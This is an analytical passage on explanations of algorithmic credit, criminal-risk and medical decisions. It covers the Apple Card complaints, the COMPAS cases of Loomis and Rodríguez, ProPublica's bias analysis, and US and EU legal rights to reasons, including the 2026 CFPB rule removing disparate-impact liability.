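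Practical limits on what people can change may widen such gaps. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) simulated these limits with partly synthetic loan data. Existing differences between men and women could grow even when the researchers assigned the limits at random. When the limits depended on race but not on sex, non-white women fared worst, receiving recommendations that were harder to carry out and less plausible. Because the researchers chose the limits, the simulation shows how the inequality could arise but does not measure its size among real borrowers.

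How researchers define the burden also affects what they find. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) counts only the extra effort required of the historically disadvantaged group and records zero if the other group needs more effort. This measure suits a study of discrimination against a particular group, but an auditor who relied on it alone would miss a greater burden on the other group.

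All these studies use a program to calculate how far a person's record is from one that would be approved. The results are good evidence that some groups have to change more than others to get a model's approval. The studies don't measure whether people in those groups then give up, spend more or wait longer, or whether a misleading refusal letter harms them further, so these effects are inferred. Lenders could test for them by recording who reapplies after a refusal and who gets approved, and comparing the groups.

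### The Apple Card complaints

The best-known complaint about sex discrimination by a credit algorithm was partly about missing explanations. Apple launched its credit card in August 2019 with the bank Goldman Sachs, which decided who got one and on what terms. In November, a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that the bank had offered him 20 times the credit limit it offered his wife, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent could not explain the difference. Others, including one of Apple's co-founders, reported similar experiences.

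The New York State Department of Financial Services analysed the bank's decisions on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. It found no unlawful discrimination, whether deliberate or caused by neutral rules with unequal effects. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit records, for example because only one was named on the mortgage. When the regulator asked about individual complaints, the bank could identify lawful reasons in every case, such as credit scores, debts and missed payments.

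But the people who complained had not received those reasons. The law required the bank to explain refusals, but not to tell a woman approved for a card why her limit was low. The bank also made customers wait six months before they could appeal. The regulator criticized the lack of transparency and the handling of appeals, and concluded that better explanations could have reduced the confusion. After the complaints became public, the bank dropped the waiting period and raised both wives' limits to match their husbands'.

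The finding doesn't show whether women tend to have weaker credit records than men, because it compared women and men with equivalent records, and the regulator did not publish average limits for each sex. It stressed that lawful inputs such as income and credit history often reflect past discrimination. For example, payday lenders, which make small, expensive short-term loans, don't usually report loans that customers repay, but unpaid ones often appear on credit reports. People with little access to ordinary banks, who are more often members of minority communities, can therefore damage their records by borrowing but not improve them by repaying. "Insufficient credit history" would be a faithful reason for refusing someone who has repaid every payday loan, but repaying another would not fix the problem.

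In June 2020, Apple and Goldman Sachs introduced Path to Apple Card, which gave some refused applicants step-by-step instructions and promised approval to those who completed them. This offer is close to the binding counterfactual that Wachter and colleagues proposed. By March 2021, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had received a card, while many others were still working through the steps. The regulator's report doesn't compare participants with similar applicants outside the programme, or break the results down by sex or race.

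## What do risk-score explanations tell judges, parole boards and defendants?

A US lender must give refused applicants its main reasons. A defendant whom software rates "high risk" may get only a score, a label and perhaps a list of the answers behind them, with nothing to show which answers mattered most. The best-known such software is COMPAS, whose developer, Northpointe (now called equivant), has treated its formula as a trade secret.

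### What does "high risk" mean?

COMPAS combines a person's criminal file and interview answers into a raw score, then converts it to a number from 1 to 10 by comparing it with other people's scores. Scores from 1 to 4 are labeled "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". An 8 means that the person scored higher than most of the comparison group, not that they have an 80% chance of reoffending.

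Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 defendants will commit a violent crime within two years. A program labels the 100 highest scorers "high risk", and 25 of them go on to commit one. The label is informative, because these people are 2.5 times as likely as the average defendant to commit a violent crime. But the other 75 don't, and a judge who sees only the words "high risk" can't tell whether they mean a probability of 25% or 75%.

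A "high risk" label can cover a modest probability of reoffending. In 2016 the US news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with later arrests. According to its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, 61.2% of men labelled "high" risk reoffended within two years, but fewer than half of the women with that label did (47.5%). Only 20% of the people predicted to commit a violent crime did so. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) showed that the two-year data kept too many of the people who reoffended, so even the 20% figure may be too high.

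"Reoffended" here means that police arrested someone for a new offence and booked them into jail. The figures therefore miss crimes that never led to an arrest and include arrests of innocent people.

The label also leaves out the crime that brought the defendant to court. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) mentions a man charged with kidnapping who had no earlier crimes and got the lowest possible score. A judge who assumed the score covered the kidnapping would badly misread it.

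A group's reoffending rate can be a reasonable starting estimate for one of its members. It becomes misleading when the description leaves out the group, the rate and the time limit, so that "about 61% of men with scores like yours were back in jail within two years" becomes "you are high risk". Wisconsin's corrections department warns that someone young and unemployed, with an early first arrest and a record of failing on supervision, will score medium or high for violence even with no violent offences. It expects its staff to disagree with about one score in ten.

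### What Eric Loomis could check

The department's warning appears in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the leading US case on such scores. Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the trial court received a background report with his COMPAS results attached.

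The results included three bars, all high on a scale from 1 to 10, for the risk of reoffending before trial, of reoffending in general and of violent reoffending. They also listed 21 questions with his answers, such as 12 earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole.

Loomis could check whether the answers used for his COMPAS scores were true, but he couldn't find out how much each one had added to the scores or who was in the comparison group. An expert witness told the trial court that the court didn't know whether those people came from Wisconsin, New York or California. The two sides also disagreed about how COMPAS used his sex. Loomis argued that it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said that it only compared men with other men.

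The trial judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision and the risk scores, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision. At a later hearing, the judge said the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS.

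Loomis appealed and lost. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin reasoned that he had seen the same report as the judge, could have corrected any wrong answers, and could have argued that other facts made the scores inaccurate. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS, but not to use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. They must also give other reasons that support the sentence independently. (The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.)

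The court also required every background report with COMPAS scores to carry written warnings:

- The developer has kept the weights and the method of calculation secret.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
- The comparison group is a national sample, and nobody had yet tested the scores on Wisconsin's population.
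- The developer designed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

These warnings are accurate but hard to act on. A judge learns that the scores of minority defendants might be too high, but not by how much, or whether a particular defendant's score is affected. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes the legal scholar Brandon Garrett's related point that the court relied on judges' discretion to discount a score, but a judge understands its calculation no better than the defence does. For example, a judge who wants to give a defendant credit for joining a drug treatment programme can't tell how many points that should offset.

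Judges may also count the same facts twice. The trial judge said that the scores corroborated the court's other findings, which included Loomis's record on supervision. But Northpointe's guide says that the scores rest largely on criminal history, so they were bound to agree with that history to some extent. Without the weights, nobody in the courtroom could tell how much the scores added to what the court already knew.

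Some evidence from Florida supports the court's view that taking account of sex makes the scores more accurate. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County didn't use it, and a woman there posed a much lower risk than a man with the same label.

### Glenn Rodríguez and question 19

Glenn Rodríguez got further than Loomis because he found a specific error and could estimate its effect. Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017) describes his case. At 16 he took part in an armed robbery in which a car dealership employee died. After 26 years in prison in New York, the last ten without a disciplinary infraction, he applied for parole. The board refused in July 2016, and one of its main concerns was his "high COMPAS risk score for prison misconduct".

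That score predicts whether someone will break the rules inside a prison. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* describes how jails can use such predictions to decide where to house people and where to put guards. The parole board instead needed to know whether Rodríguez would be safe to release, and the label "high risk" doesn't show which outcome it refers to.

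The person who filled in Rodríguez's form answered yes to question 19, which asked whether he seemed to have "notable disciplinary issues". Rodríguez persuaded other prisoners to show him their results. One had the same answers as Rodríguez except on question 19. Another prisoner's answer to that question was changed from yes to no, and his score fell from 8 to 1.

Rodríguez had in effect worked out a counterfactual explanation by hand. He had inferred it from other men's forms and couldn't run the program on his own form, so it wasn't proof. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, he could not explain how the error had affected his score without knowing the weights.

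Besides the secrecy, he had another problem, which was that he couldn't get the form corrected. The prison official responsible for his assessment agreed in writing that the answer should change, but nobody redid the assessment, and he went back to the board in January 2017 with the same score. He had to argue for release despite it, and this time he succeeded. Rudin and colleagues conclude from his case that people need to see the scoring formula as well as the data that goes into it. That would have strengthened his argument, but he also needed a procedure that obliged someone to correct the form.

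A low score doesn't guarantee release. Heller, Green and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Fairer Parole Process*, examined parole refusals in New York for the Vera Institute of Justice, a research and reform organisation. The board cited the original crime in 90% of the interviews they sampled and vague concerns about public safety in 40%. Some of the people refused had low COMPAS scores. San Quentin News' *Prisons block artificial intelligence use for parole suitability* describes a Vera review of 168 transcripts in which most of the people refused had low scores. These refusals show that boards feel free to set a low score aside, though a sample of refusals can't show how often a low score helps.

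Prisoners can sometimes use a good score on appeal. In one New York case, the parole board's appeals unit overturned a decision that refused a prisoner parole after he complained that the board had ignored or departed from his COMPAS results (New York State Board of Parole, *Administrative Appeal Decision*, 2021).

### Did ProPublica misdescribe COMPAS?

ProPublica made two claims about race, one about how COMPAS calculates its scores and one about how often the scores are wrong. Later accounts often conflate them, but the evidence for the claim about errors is much stronger.

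ProPublica didn't have access to the formula, so it built its own statistical model to predict whether COMPAS would rate a defendant above "low". The model used the defendant's race, sex, age, earlier offences, current charge and later reoffending. Black defendants were 45% more likely to be rated above "low" than white defendants with the same other characteristics. The model was a kind of post hoc explanation of COMPAS, in which race was one of the reasons for a high score.

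Rudin and colleagues argue that the explanation was unfaithful because it handled age badly. ProPublica had sorted people into three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. The median age was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants, and the model treated those two ages as the same. COMPAS apparently doesn't. For people up to about 33, Rudin and colleagues estimate that age contributes this much to the raw score for general reoffending:

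$$f(\text{age}) = -0.056 \times \text{age} - 0.179.$$

By this formula, a 27-year-old scores about 0.34 points higher than a 33-year-old with the same record. A model that doesn't account for age differences within a band will attribute some of the effect of age to race if the Black defendants in the band tend to be younger.

To derive the formula, the researchers found the lowest COMPAS score at each age. Most people with these scores had no criminal history, so the researchers assumed that age alone accounted for their scores. They then subtracted the age effect from everyone's score and used several methods to predict the remainder, with and without race as an input. Adding race reduced the most accurate method's typical error only from 0.520 to 0.506 points. The researchers concluded that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly after accounting for age and criminal history.

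This test could miss a meaningful difference. Suppose COMPAS gave one of two equally large racial groups 0.24 points more than the other, for reasons unrelated to age or criminal history. Adding race would then reduce the typical error by about as much as it did here, since $\sqrt{0.520^2 - 0.24^2/4} \approx 0.506$. By the formula above, 0.24 points is equivalent to an age difference of about four years. So the result is evidence against a large dependence on race, but a moderate one remains possible.

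Rudin and colleagues also lacked the answers to 22 questions about work, education and drug use. The COMPAS questionnaire includes a question about how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. The answer could be a proxy for poverty and, indirectly, for race. The researchers stress that nobody outside the company can verify their reconstruction.

The 2018 version of *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* wrongly says that ProPublica assumed a straight-line relationship between age and COMPAS scores, when ProPublica had used three age bands. The published version (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) says more cautiously that ProPublica's assumptions about age don't match the data. The main objection still holds, because wide age bands can also make an effect of age look like an effect of race.

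Northpointe's guide for COMPAS practitioners gives a formula for the violence score in which age is multiplied by a weight, so each extra year should lower the score by the same amount. Rudin and colleagues had found that the effect of a year shrinks as people get older. Northpointe answered that the formula was a "clearly informal description" in a guide that was never meant to be technical. Rudin and colleagues responded, "It is an equation!" If they are right about age, Northpointe gave the people who used COMPAS an inaccurate account of it.

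Other parts of the reply were more damaging to the critics. Rudin and colleagues were surprised to find only a weak link between the scores and criminal history. Northpointe pointed out that Rudin's team had counted charges, while COMPAS counts arrests. When the team switched to arrests, the link became somewhat clearer. The company also rejects the common claim that COMPAS bases its risk scores on 137 inputs. The *Official Response to Science Advances* from equivant says that most of these questions assess people's needs and don't affect their risk scores. Rudin and colleagues accept that the violence score uses at most 26 inputs.

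Northpointe added that every agency that uses COMPAS can see the variables and the scoring logic. But Loomis and Rodríguez, the people being scored, had no such access.

### Unequal errors

ProPublica's other finding comes from counting who got which rating and who reoffended, so it doesn't depend on any theory about the formula. The first row of this table is calculated from ProPublica's counts.

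| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share rated medium or high | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share rated low | 28% | 48% |
| Of those rated medium or high, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated above "low". The data error Barenstein found makes the figures in the first and last rows too high but doesn't affect the middle two.

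Northpointe used a different definition of fairness and disputed that this amounts to bias. As the last row shows, a medium or high rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Flores and colleagues, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also concluded that ProPublica had failed to show that COMPAS is racially biased.

Both sides' figures can be right, because the four rows are linked. Let $p$ be the share of a group that reoffends, $v$ the share of those with a higher rating who reoffend, and $t$ the share of reoffenders who had a higher rating. The share of non-reoffenders who get a higher rating is then

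$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-v}{v} \times t.$$

If $v$ and $t$ are the same for two groups, the group that reoffends more often must also have a higher rate of false alarms. If $v$ were 61% and $t$ were 65% for both groups, then at the reoffending rates in the table, 44% of Black non-reoffenders and 27% of white non-reoffenders would still get a higher rating. Most of the gap ProPublica found would remain, even though a higher rating would be equally reliable for both groups.

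This explains how the gap arises, but the gap can still be harmful. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same behaviour, the rates in the first row are already biased, and that bias can't be seen in the last row.

Even a completely transparent rule can produce unequal errors. Rudin and colleagues tested one that predicts an arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and nobody else. False alarms were about 10 percentage points more common among Black defendants, because they were younger on average. Telling a defendant "You are rated high risk because you are under 25" would explain the rule accurately and clearly, but it would not reduce that gap.

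ProPublica measured how errors differed between groups but not what judges did with the scores, so nobody knows how many Black defendants stayed in jail because of a false alarm. Many fairness studies have since reused its data, including several of the experiments on explanations. Bao, Zhou and colleagues caution in *It's COMPASlicated* that researchers who use such data as a benchmark often ignore the complexities of criminal justice, so a method that does well on the benchmark may not be useful to a court.

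### Do people use the scores evenly?

Decision-makers might respond differently to the same risk score depending on the defendant's race, but the evidence from laypeople is mixed. *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020) reports that in a 2019 study by Green and Chen, online crowd workers who had help from a risk assessment were more likely to predict a higher risk for Black defendants. It also notes that Dressel and Farid, who used crowd workers too, found no effect of race on people's predictions.

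In a 2020 experiment by Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan, real judges read about an invented defendant and chose a sentence. Adding a risk assessment made them less likely to imprison a relatively affluent defendant and more likely to imprison a relatively poor one. The assessment may have led judges to see poverty as a sign of danger rather than as grounds for leniency. Prison Legal News' *Computer Risk Assessments Gaining Popularity Granting Paroles* quotes an earlier objection by the law professor Sonja Starr that using factors such as employment amounts to sentencing people differently for being poor.

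In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk assessment when they set bail. Megan Stevenson found that this only slightly increased the number of people released before trial, and that the increase faded as judges returned to their old habits. After allowing for different trends in different parts of the state, Stevenson found that the reform had no effect on racial disparities in detention. Each rating came with a recommendation, and Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to override a recommendation of release without money bail for Black defendants with a moderate rating than for white defendants with the same rating.

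Both findings can be true. Judges may have applied the new system unevenly without making the overall disparity larger than it would have been under the old system.

These studies all test the effect of a score or a recommendation, but none varied the explanation that came with it. They therefore can't show whether a list of reasons, or a plain statement such as "about half of women with this rating reoffend", would have made the decisions more equal. An experiment could give judges the same score with different explanations. The parole experiment by Daish and colleagues was similar in that it used bias charts, but its participants were laypeople and its charts were random.

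### When the label decides

In some places, risk labels now have more influence than Loomis's had on his sentence, at least by his judge's account. Police in Spain use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner will suffer more of it, and the rating guides how much protection she gets. Officers can raise the rating, but a 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation found that they nearly always kept the software's rating. The worst mistake is a rating that is too low. The lowest rating used to be "not appreciated", meaning no appreciable risk, but a 2025 update removed that label, so every case now counts as at least "low" risk. The change gives women less false reassurance, even if the calculation behind the rating is no more accurate.

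Louisiana has gone further and made a risk rating binding. ProPublica's *An algorithm deemed this nearly blind 70-year-old prisoner a "moderate risk"* (2025) describes Calvin Alexander, who was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record. His parole hearing was approaching when a new law made him ineligible because of his rating.

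The software, called TIGER, bases its ratings mainly on facts about prisoners that can't change and doesn't count their efforts to reform. Alexander could get a complete and accurate list of the reasons for his rating and still find nothing he could improve. Unlike Rodríguez, he had no board to argue with. Thousands of prisoners lose the chance of early release this way under the Louisiana law.

Civil rights lawyers told ProPublica that the law could harm Black prisoners most, because the software relies partly on factors that differ by race. The state could test this prediction by comparing the shares of Black and white prisoners who have lost eligibility, and by checking how often people with a "moderate" rating reoffended when the board could still release them.

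## Do legal rights to an explanation require one that people can use?

US credit law requires lenders to give true reasons for refusing credit, but the reasons do not have to be useful to the applicant. European law comes closer to requiring both. The main US federal rules on medical software give patients no right to an explanation. They cover what clinicians can check and what hospitals must do about discrimination.

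| Law | Who has a right to what | Must it be accurate? | Must it be understandable? | Must it help with a challenge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US credit law | Refused applicants: the principal reasons | Yes | Only in that reasons must be specific | No |
| EU data-protection law | People subject to significant automated decisions: how their data led to the result | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | People harmed by decisions that rest on certain high-risk systems: the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Not expressly | Yes | This is an aim, not a test |
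| US law on clinical decision support | Clinicians: the basis for a recommendation, if the software is to escape regulation as a device | Not expressly | Yes | Yes, enough for an independent review |
| US rule on discrimination in patient care | Nobody | – | – | – |

### What a US lender has to write

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, is responsible for Regulation B, which sets out the detailed rules. Once an application is complete, the lender has 30 days to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give its reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The same duty applies when a lender closes an account or refuses to raise a credit limit. The Apple Card customers who complained about low limits had no right to reasons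 when the bank approved their applications, but customers do have that right if they ask for a higher limit and the bank refuses.

The CFPB's official comments on these notices, *Comment for 1002.9*, require the reasons to "accurately describe" the factors that the lender considered or scored. The lender can't leave out any principal reason, even when the applicant won't see what a factor such as "age of automobile" has to do with repaying a loan. If a fixed rule caused the refusal, such as one against recent bankruptcy, the letter must name that rule. If a program scored the application and a person then reviewed it, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed.

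The comments require much less clarity about what a reason means. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. Most people could guess that, but someone who reads "number of accounts" may not know whether they have too many or too few.

Lenders also have some freedom in choosing which reasons to list. They may use either of the two points-based methods described earlier, or any other method with substantially similar results. The two approved methods can rank reasons differently. In the earlier example, an applicant got 20 points for length of employment and 60 for existing debt, and employment came first in the comparison with people who only just passed. If the averages for all applicants were 30 and 72, the other method would show a shortfall of 10 points for employment and 12 for debt, so debt would come first. A lender giving only one reason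 could lawfully list either.

The comments also do not specify how to check that a list of SHAP scores describes a model accurately. This matters because different measures of that accuracy can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

### Two circulars and their withdrawal

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (May 2022) covers lenders whose models are too complicated for them to explain. It says that a lender's failure to understand its own model is no defence, and that a lender may not use a model if it can't give specific and accurate reasons. A footnote adds that lenders must be able to validate post hoc explanations, because these only approximate the model, and that this may be impossible for less interpretable models. Read strictly, the footnote would have made many uses of SHAP and LIME in refusal letters hard to defend.

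The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) said that lenders could not simply tick the nearest reason on the checklist in the agency's sample forms. If an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender treated the profession as a clue to future income. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the letter might have to name the type of shop or goods. The second example resembles a 2008 case in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the card company CompuCredit had reduced credit limits partly because customers used businesses such as pawn shops and nightclubs.

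The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 guidance documents it withdrew that day. In its notice, the agency called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but said it should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime, according to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*.

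The withdrawal had limited legal effect because the circulars had never created duties of their own, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* notes that the statute and the official comments, which require accuracy, still stand. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) has advised lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court. But a lender that writes "insufficient projected income" when it refused someone because of their profession now probably has less to fear from the CFPB, even if a judge might still find the letter inaccurate.

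### An accurate letter from a lender whose model disadvantages a group

On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule, effective 21 July, that removed disparate-impact liability from Regulation B but did not change the notice requirements. Under disparate-impact liability, also called the effects test, a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful because of its unequal effects.

Suppose a lender's model for personal loans uses how long applicants have lived at their address. It approves 60% of applicants in group A and 42% in group B, whose members are more likely to rent and therefore move more often. A refused applicant from group B gets a letter that correctly gives "length of residence" as the main reason.

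Before the change, the applicant could argue that the model had a discriminatory effect, even if the lender didn't intend one. The lender could reply that using length of residence met a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will default. The applicant could still win if another practice would meet that need equally well with less unequal results. For example, a model that used rent payment records might approve 55 of every 100 applicants in one group and 47 in the other, with the same default rate.

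According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), Regulation B now treats a neutral factor as unlawful only if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it intending to help or harm people because of that characteristic. The applicant would have to prove the lender's intent, and the words "length of residence" are no evidence of it. Intent is even harder to prove with a machine-learning model, which can pick up a proxy that nobody chose.

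The letter was never much help with an effects claim, because it covers one person and the claim depends on two approval rates that only someone with the lender's records can calculate. The applicant needed a regulator to calculate them or a lawsuit to obtain the records. The new rule doesn't change the letter, but it takes away most of what the CFPB could do with the approval rates.

### Does "on the basis of" cover effects?

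The CFPB bases its case mainly on the wording of the statute. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that a law against discrimination covers unequal effects when its text refers to the consequences of actions and not just to people's state of mind, and when that reading fits the law's purpose. The court found such language in the Fair Housing Act. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act makes it unlawful to "discriminate" against an applicant "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics, and the CFPB concludes in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) that this wording refers only to how a lender treats people. When the Federal Reserve wrote the effects test into Regulation B in 1977, it relied entirely on what congressional committees had said about the law.

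The agency also appeals to the Act's purpose. It fears that lenders worried about unequal results will consider race or sex when they design their policies, which the Act was meant to prevent, or will avoid new methods because they can't predict the effects on each group. It questions whether disparate-impact liability is constitutional for some groups, but doesn't decide the point.

About 64,500 people and organisations commented on the proposal, and most opposed it. Critics say the agency has misread the text. The National Association of Consumer Advocates' *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025) argues that the phrase "on the basis of" itself refers to effects. NCLC adds that the Supreme Court drew attention to the same phrase in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the 1971 employment case that established the effects test, and that Congress has amended the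 credit law several times since 1977 without changing the test.

The legislative history supports the critics. The Senate report on the 1976 amendments says that courts and agencies may look at the effects of a lender's practices, and it cites *Griggs* as a guide. The CFPB quotes this passage and accepts that a House report points the same way, but argues that such reports can't supply what the text lacks. The dispute therefore depends on how much weight judges give a committee's account of a briefly worded law, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on this statute.

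The argument about purpose is more evenly balanced. The CFPB is right that the effects test makes lenders think about race, because the lender in the example would have to compare results by group to find the rent-payment model. But comparing a model's results by race is different from using race to decide on an applicant. The effects test also gave the lender a reason to look for that model. Profit alone gives it little reason, because the two models have the same default rate and approve the same number of people if the groups are of equal size. This weakens one industry commenter's argument that lenders already have every incentive to lend to all creditworthy people.

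Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), an industry-side blog that defends the rule, claims that lenders can now "focus on actual discriminatory outcomes rather than theoretical ones". That description doesn't fit the rule well, because outcomes alone no longer count as discrimination under it.

### The lawsuits, and the laws that still cover effects

The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued over the rule on 27 May 2026 in the federal court for the District of Columbia. They argue that the statute covers unequal effects and that the CFPB broke the law on how agencies make rules. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), they didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and the two sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027. The blog predicts that the case will reach the Supreme Court and says the court's conservative majority may well side with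 the agency.

The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed a second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The CFPB's reading of the Act doesn't bind either court, because a 2024 Supreme Court decision left judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. For this reason, one industry group had urged the agency to delete the effects test without declaring that the Act excludes it.

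The Fair Housing Act still covers the effects of mortgage lending and of other loans secured on a home, so the change matters most to applicants refused credit cards, car loans or personal loans. Their best remaining route is often state law. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong protections.

These alternatives are also under pressure. In January 2026 the federal housing department proposed repealing its disparate-impact regulation, although that would not undo the 2015 Supreme Court decision. In August the FTC stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association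 sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

Deliberate discrimination, including the deliberate use of a proxy, remains unlawful everywhere, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes. But a lender that discriminates on purpose has the most reason to send a misleading letter.

### Europe: enough to contest the decision

EU law bases the right to an explanation on what a person needs to know in order to object. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), someone subject to a significant, fully automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check.

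The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to produce the result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The court linked the right to the person's ability to contest the decision. It suggested that a company might meet the duty by saying how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

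If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or data-protection authority, which then balances the two sides' interests. Eric Loomis had no such option in Wisconsin, where nobody in the courtroom saw the weights used to calculate his risk scores.

This is a higher standard than the American one, but it has gaps. People have to ask for an explanation, whereas US lenders must respond whenever they refuse someone. The right covers only automated decisions, although the same court ruled in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can count as one if a lender relies heavily on it. A counterfactual can be clear and true but still not help someone who can't make the change it describes. The customer also learns nothing about how the model treats other people, so they wouldn't see a pattern of unequal treatment.

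Article 86 of the EU's AI Act can apply even when a human takes part in the decision. It covers decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, if they significantly affect someone in a way that person considers harmful. The organisation using the system must give that person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Most diagnostic software counts as high-risk under medical device law, not under the list that Article 86 refers to, so the article usually won't cover a patient who receives a wrong diagnosis.

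Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems. The proposal didn't change Article 86's date, but the right to an explanation depends on the same classification of systems, so a delay would make it less certain whom people could enforce that right against in the meantime.

### Medicine: a basis for clinicians to review

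The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some programs that advise clinicians, if the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. Programs that analyse medical images don't qualify, so this exemption never covered the X-ray models and heat maps in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance and relaxed its approach to some software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options.

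The exemption requires that clinicians be able to review the basis for the advice, but not that they catch mistakes when they do. In the experiment with CORA, the dermatology system, physicians could read every cited passage and still gave up correct answers when a passage seemed to support a wrong one.

A 2024 regulation that implements the Affordable Care Act bars hospitals and other providers that receive federal money from discriminating through the tools they use in patient care. Since May 2025 they have also had to make reasonable efforts to find out which tools use race, sex, age or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

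Looking for such inputs would not have exposed the problem with the care-management algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs, because race was not one of its inputs. The general ban could still apply to a tool like that, but a hospital would have to compare results by race to find the problem. Patients get no explanation under this rule.

Since January 2025, makers of certified health-record software have had to let users see information about predictive tools, such as the data used to train them and how developers tested them for fairness. In December 2025, the federal health department proposed dropping this requirement. A hospital choosing a tool could use this information to ask whether it makes more errors for some groups of patients before any patient is affected, though few clinicians may read it during a busy shift.

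### Compliance without understanding

Opponents of a duty to explain argue that institutions will meet it with text that satisfies the rule but helps nobody. US credit notices strongly support this argument. A lender can comply by listing only reasons that would not lead to approval if the applicant acted on them. It can also leave out how a factor affected the decision and choose whichever approved method produces the more convenient list. Drafting accurate letters may even take a compliance team's attention away from approval rates.

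Defenders reply that even a poor list of reasons can expose a mistake. Someone who reads "delinquent credit obligations" and has never missed a payment knows that something is wrong, even without understanding the model. Congress had this use in mind in 1976. It helps more in credit than in parole, because another federal law requires credit bureaus to investigate disputed entries, while Glenn Rodríguez found an error in his risk assessment and couldn't get anyone to correct it. But the benefit depends on whether the letter includes the mistaken entry.

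The other reply is the Senate's 1976 argument that having to give reasons deters lenders from discriminating. Such a duty could protect even people who never read the lender's letter, because a lender that must give accurate reasons has a reason to choose a model it can explain. The CFPB made both points forcefully in 2022, but it supported the deterrence claim with a Senate report and court opinions rather than measurements of what lenders do.

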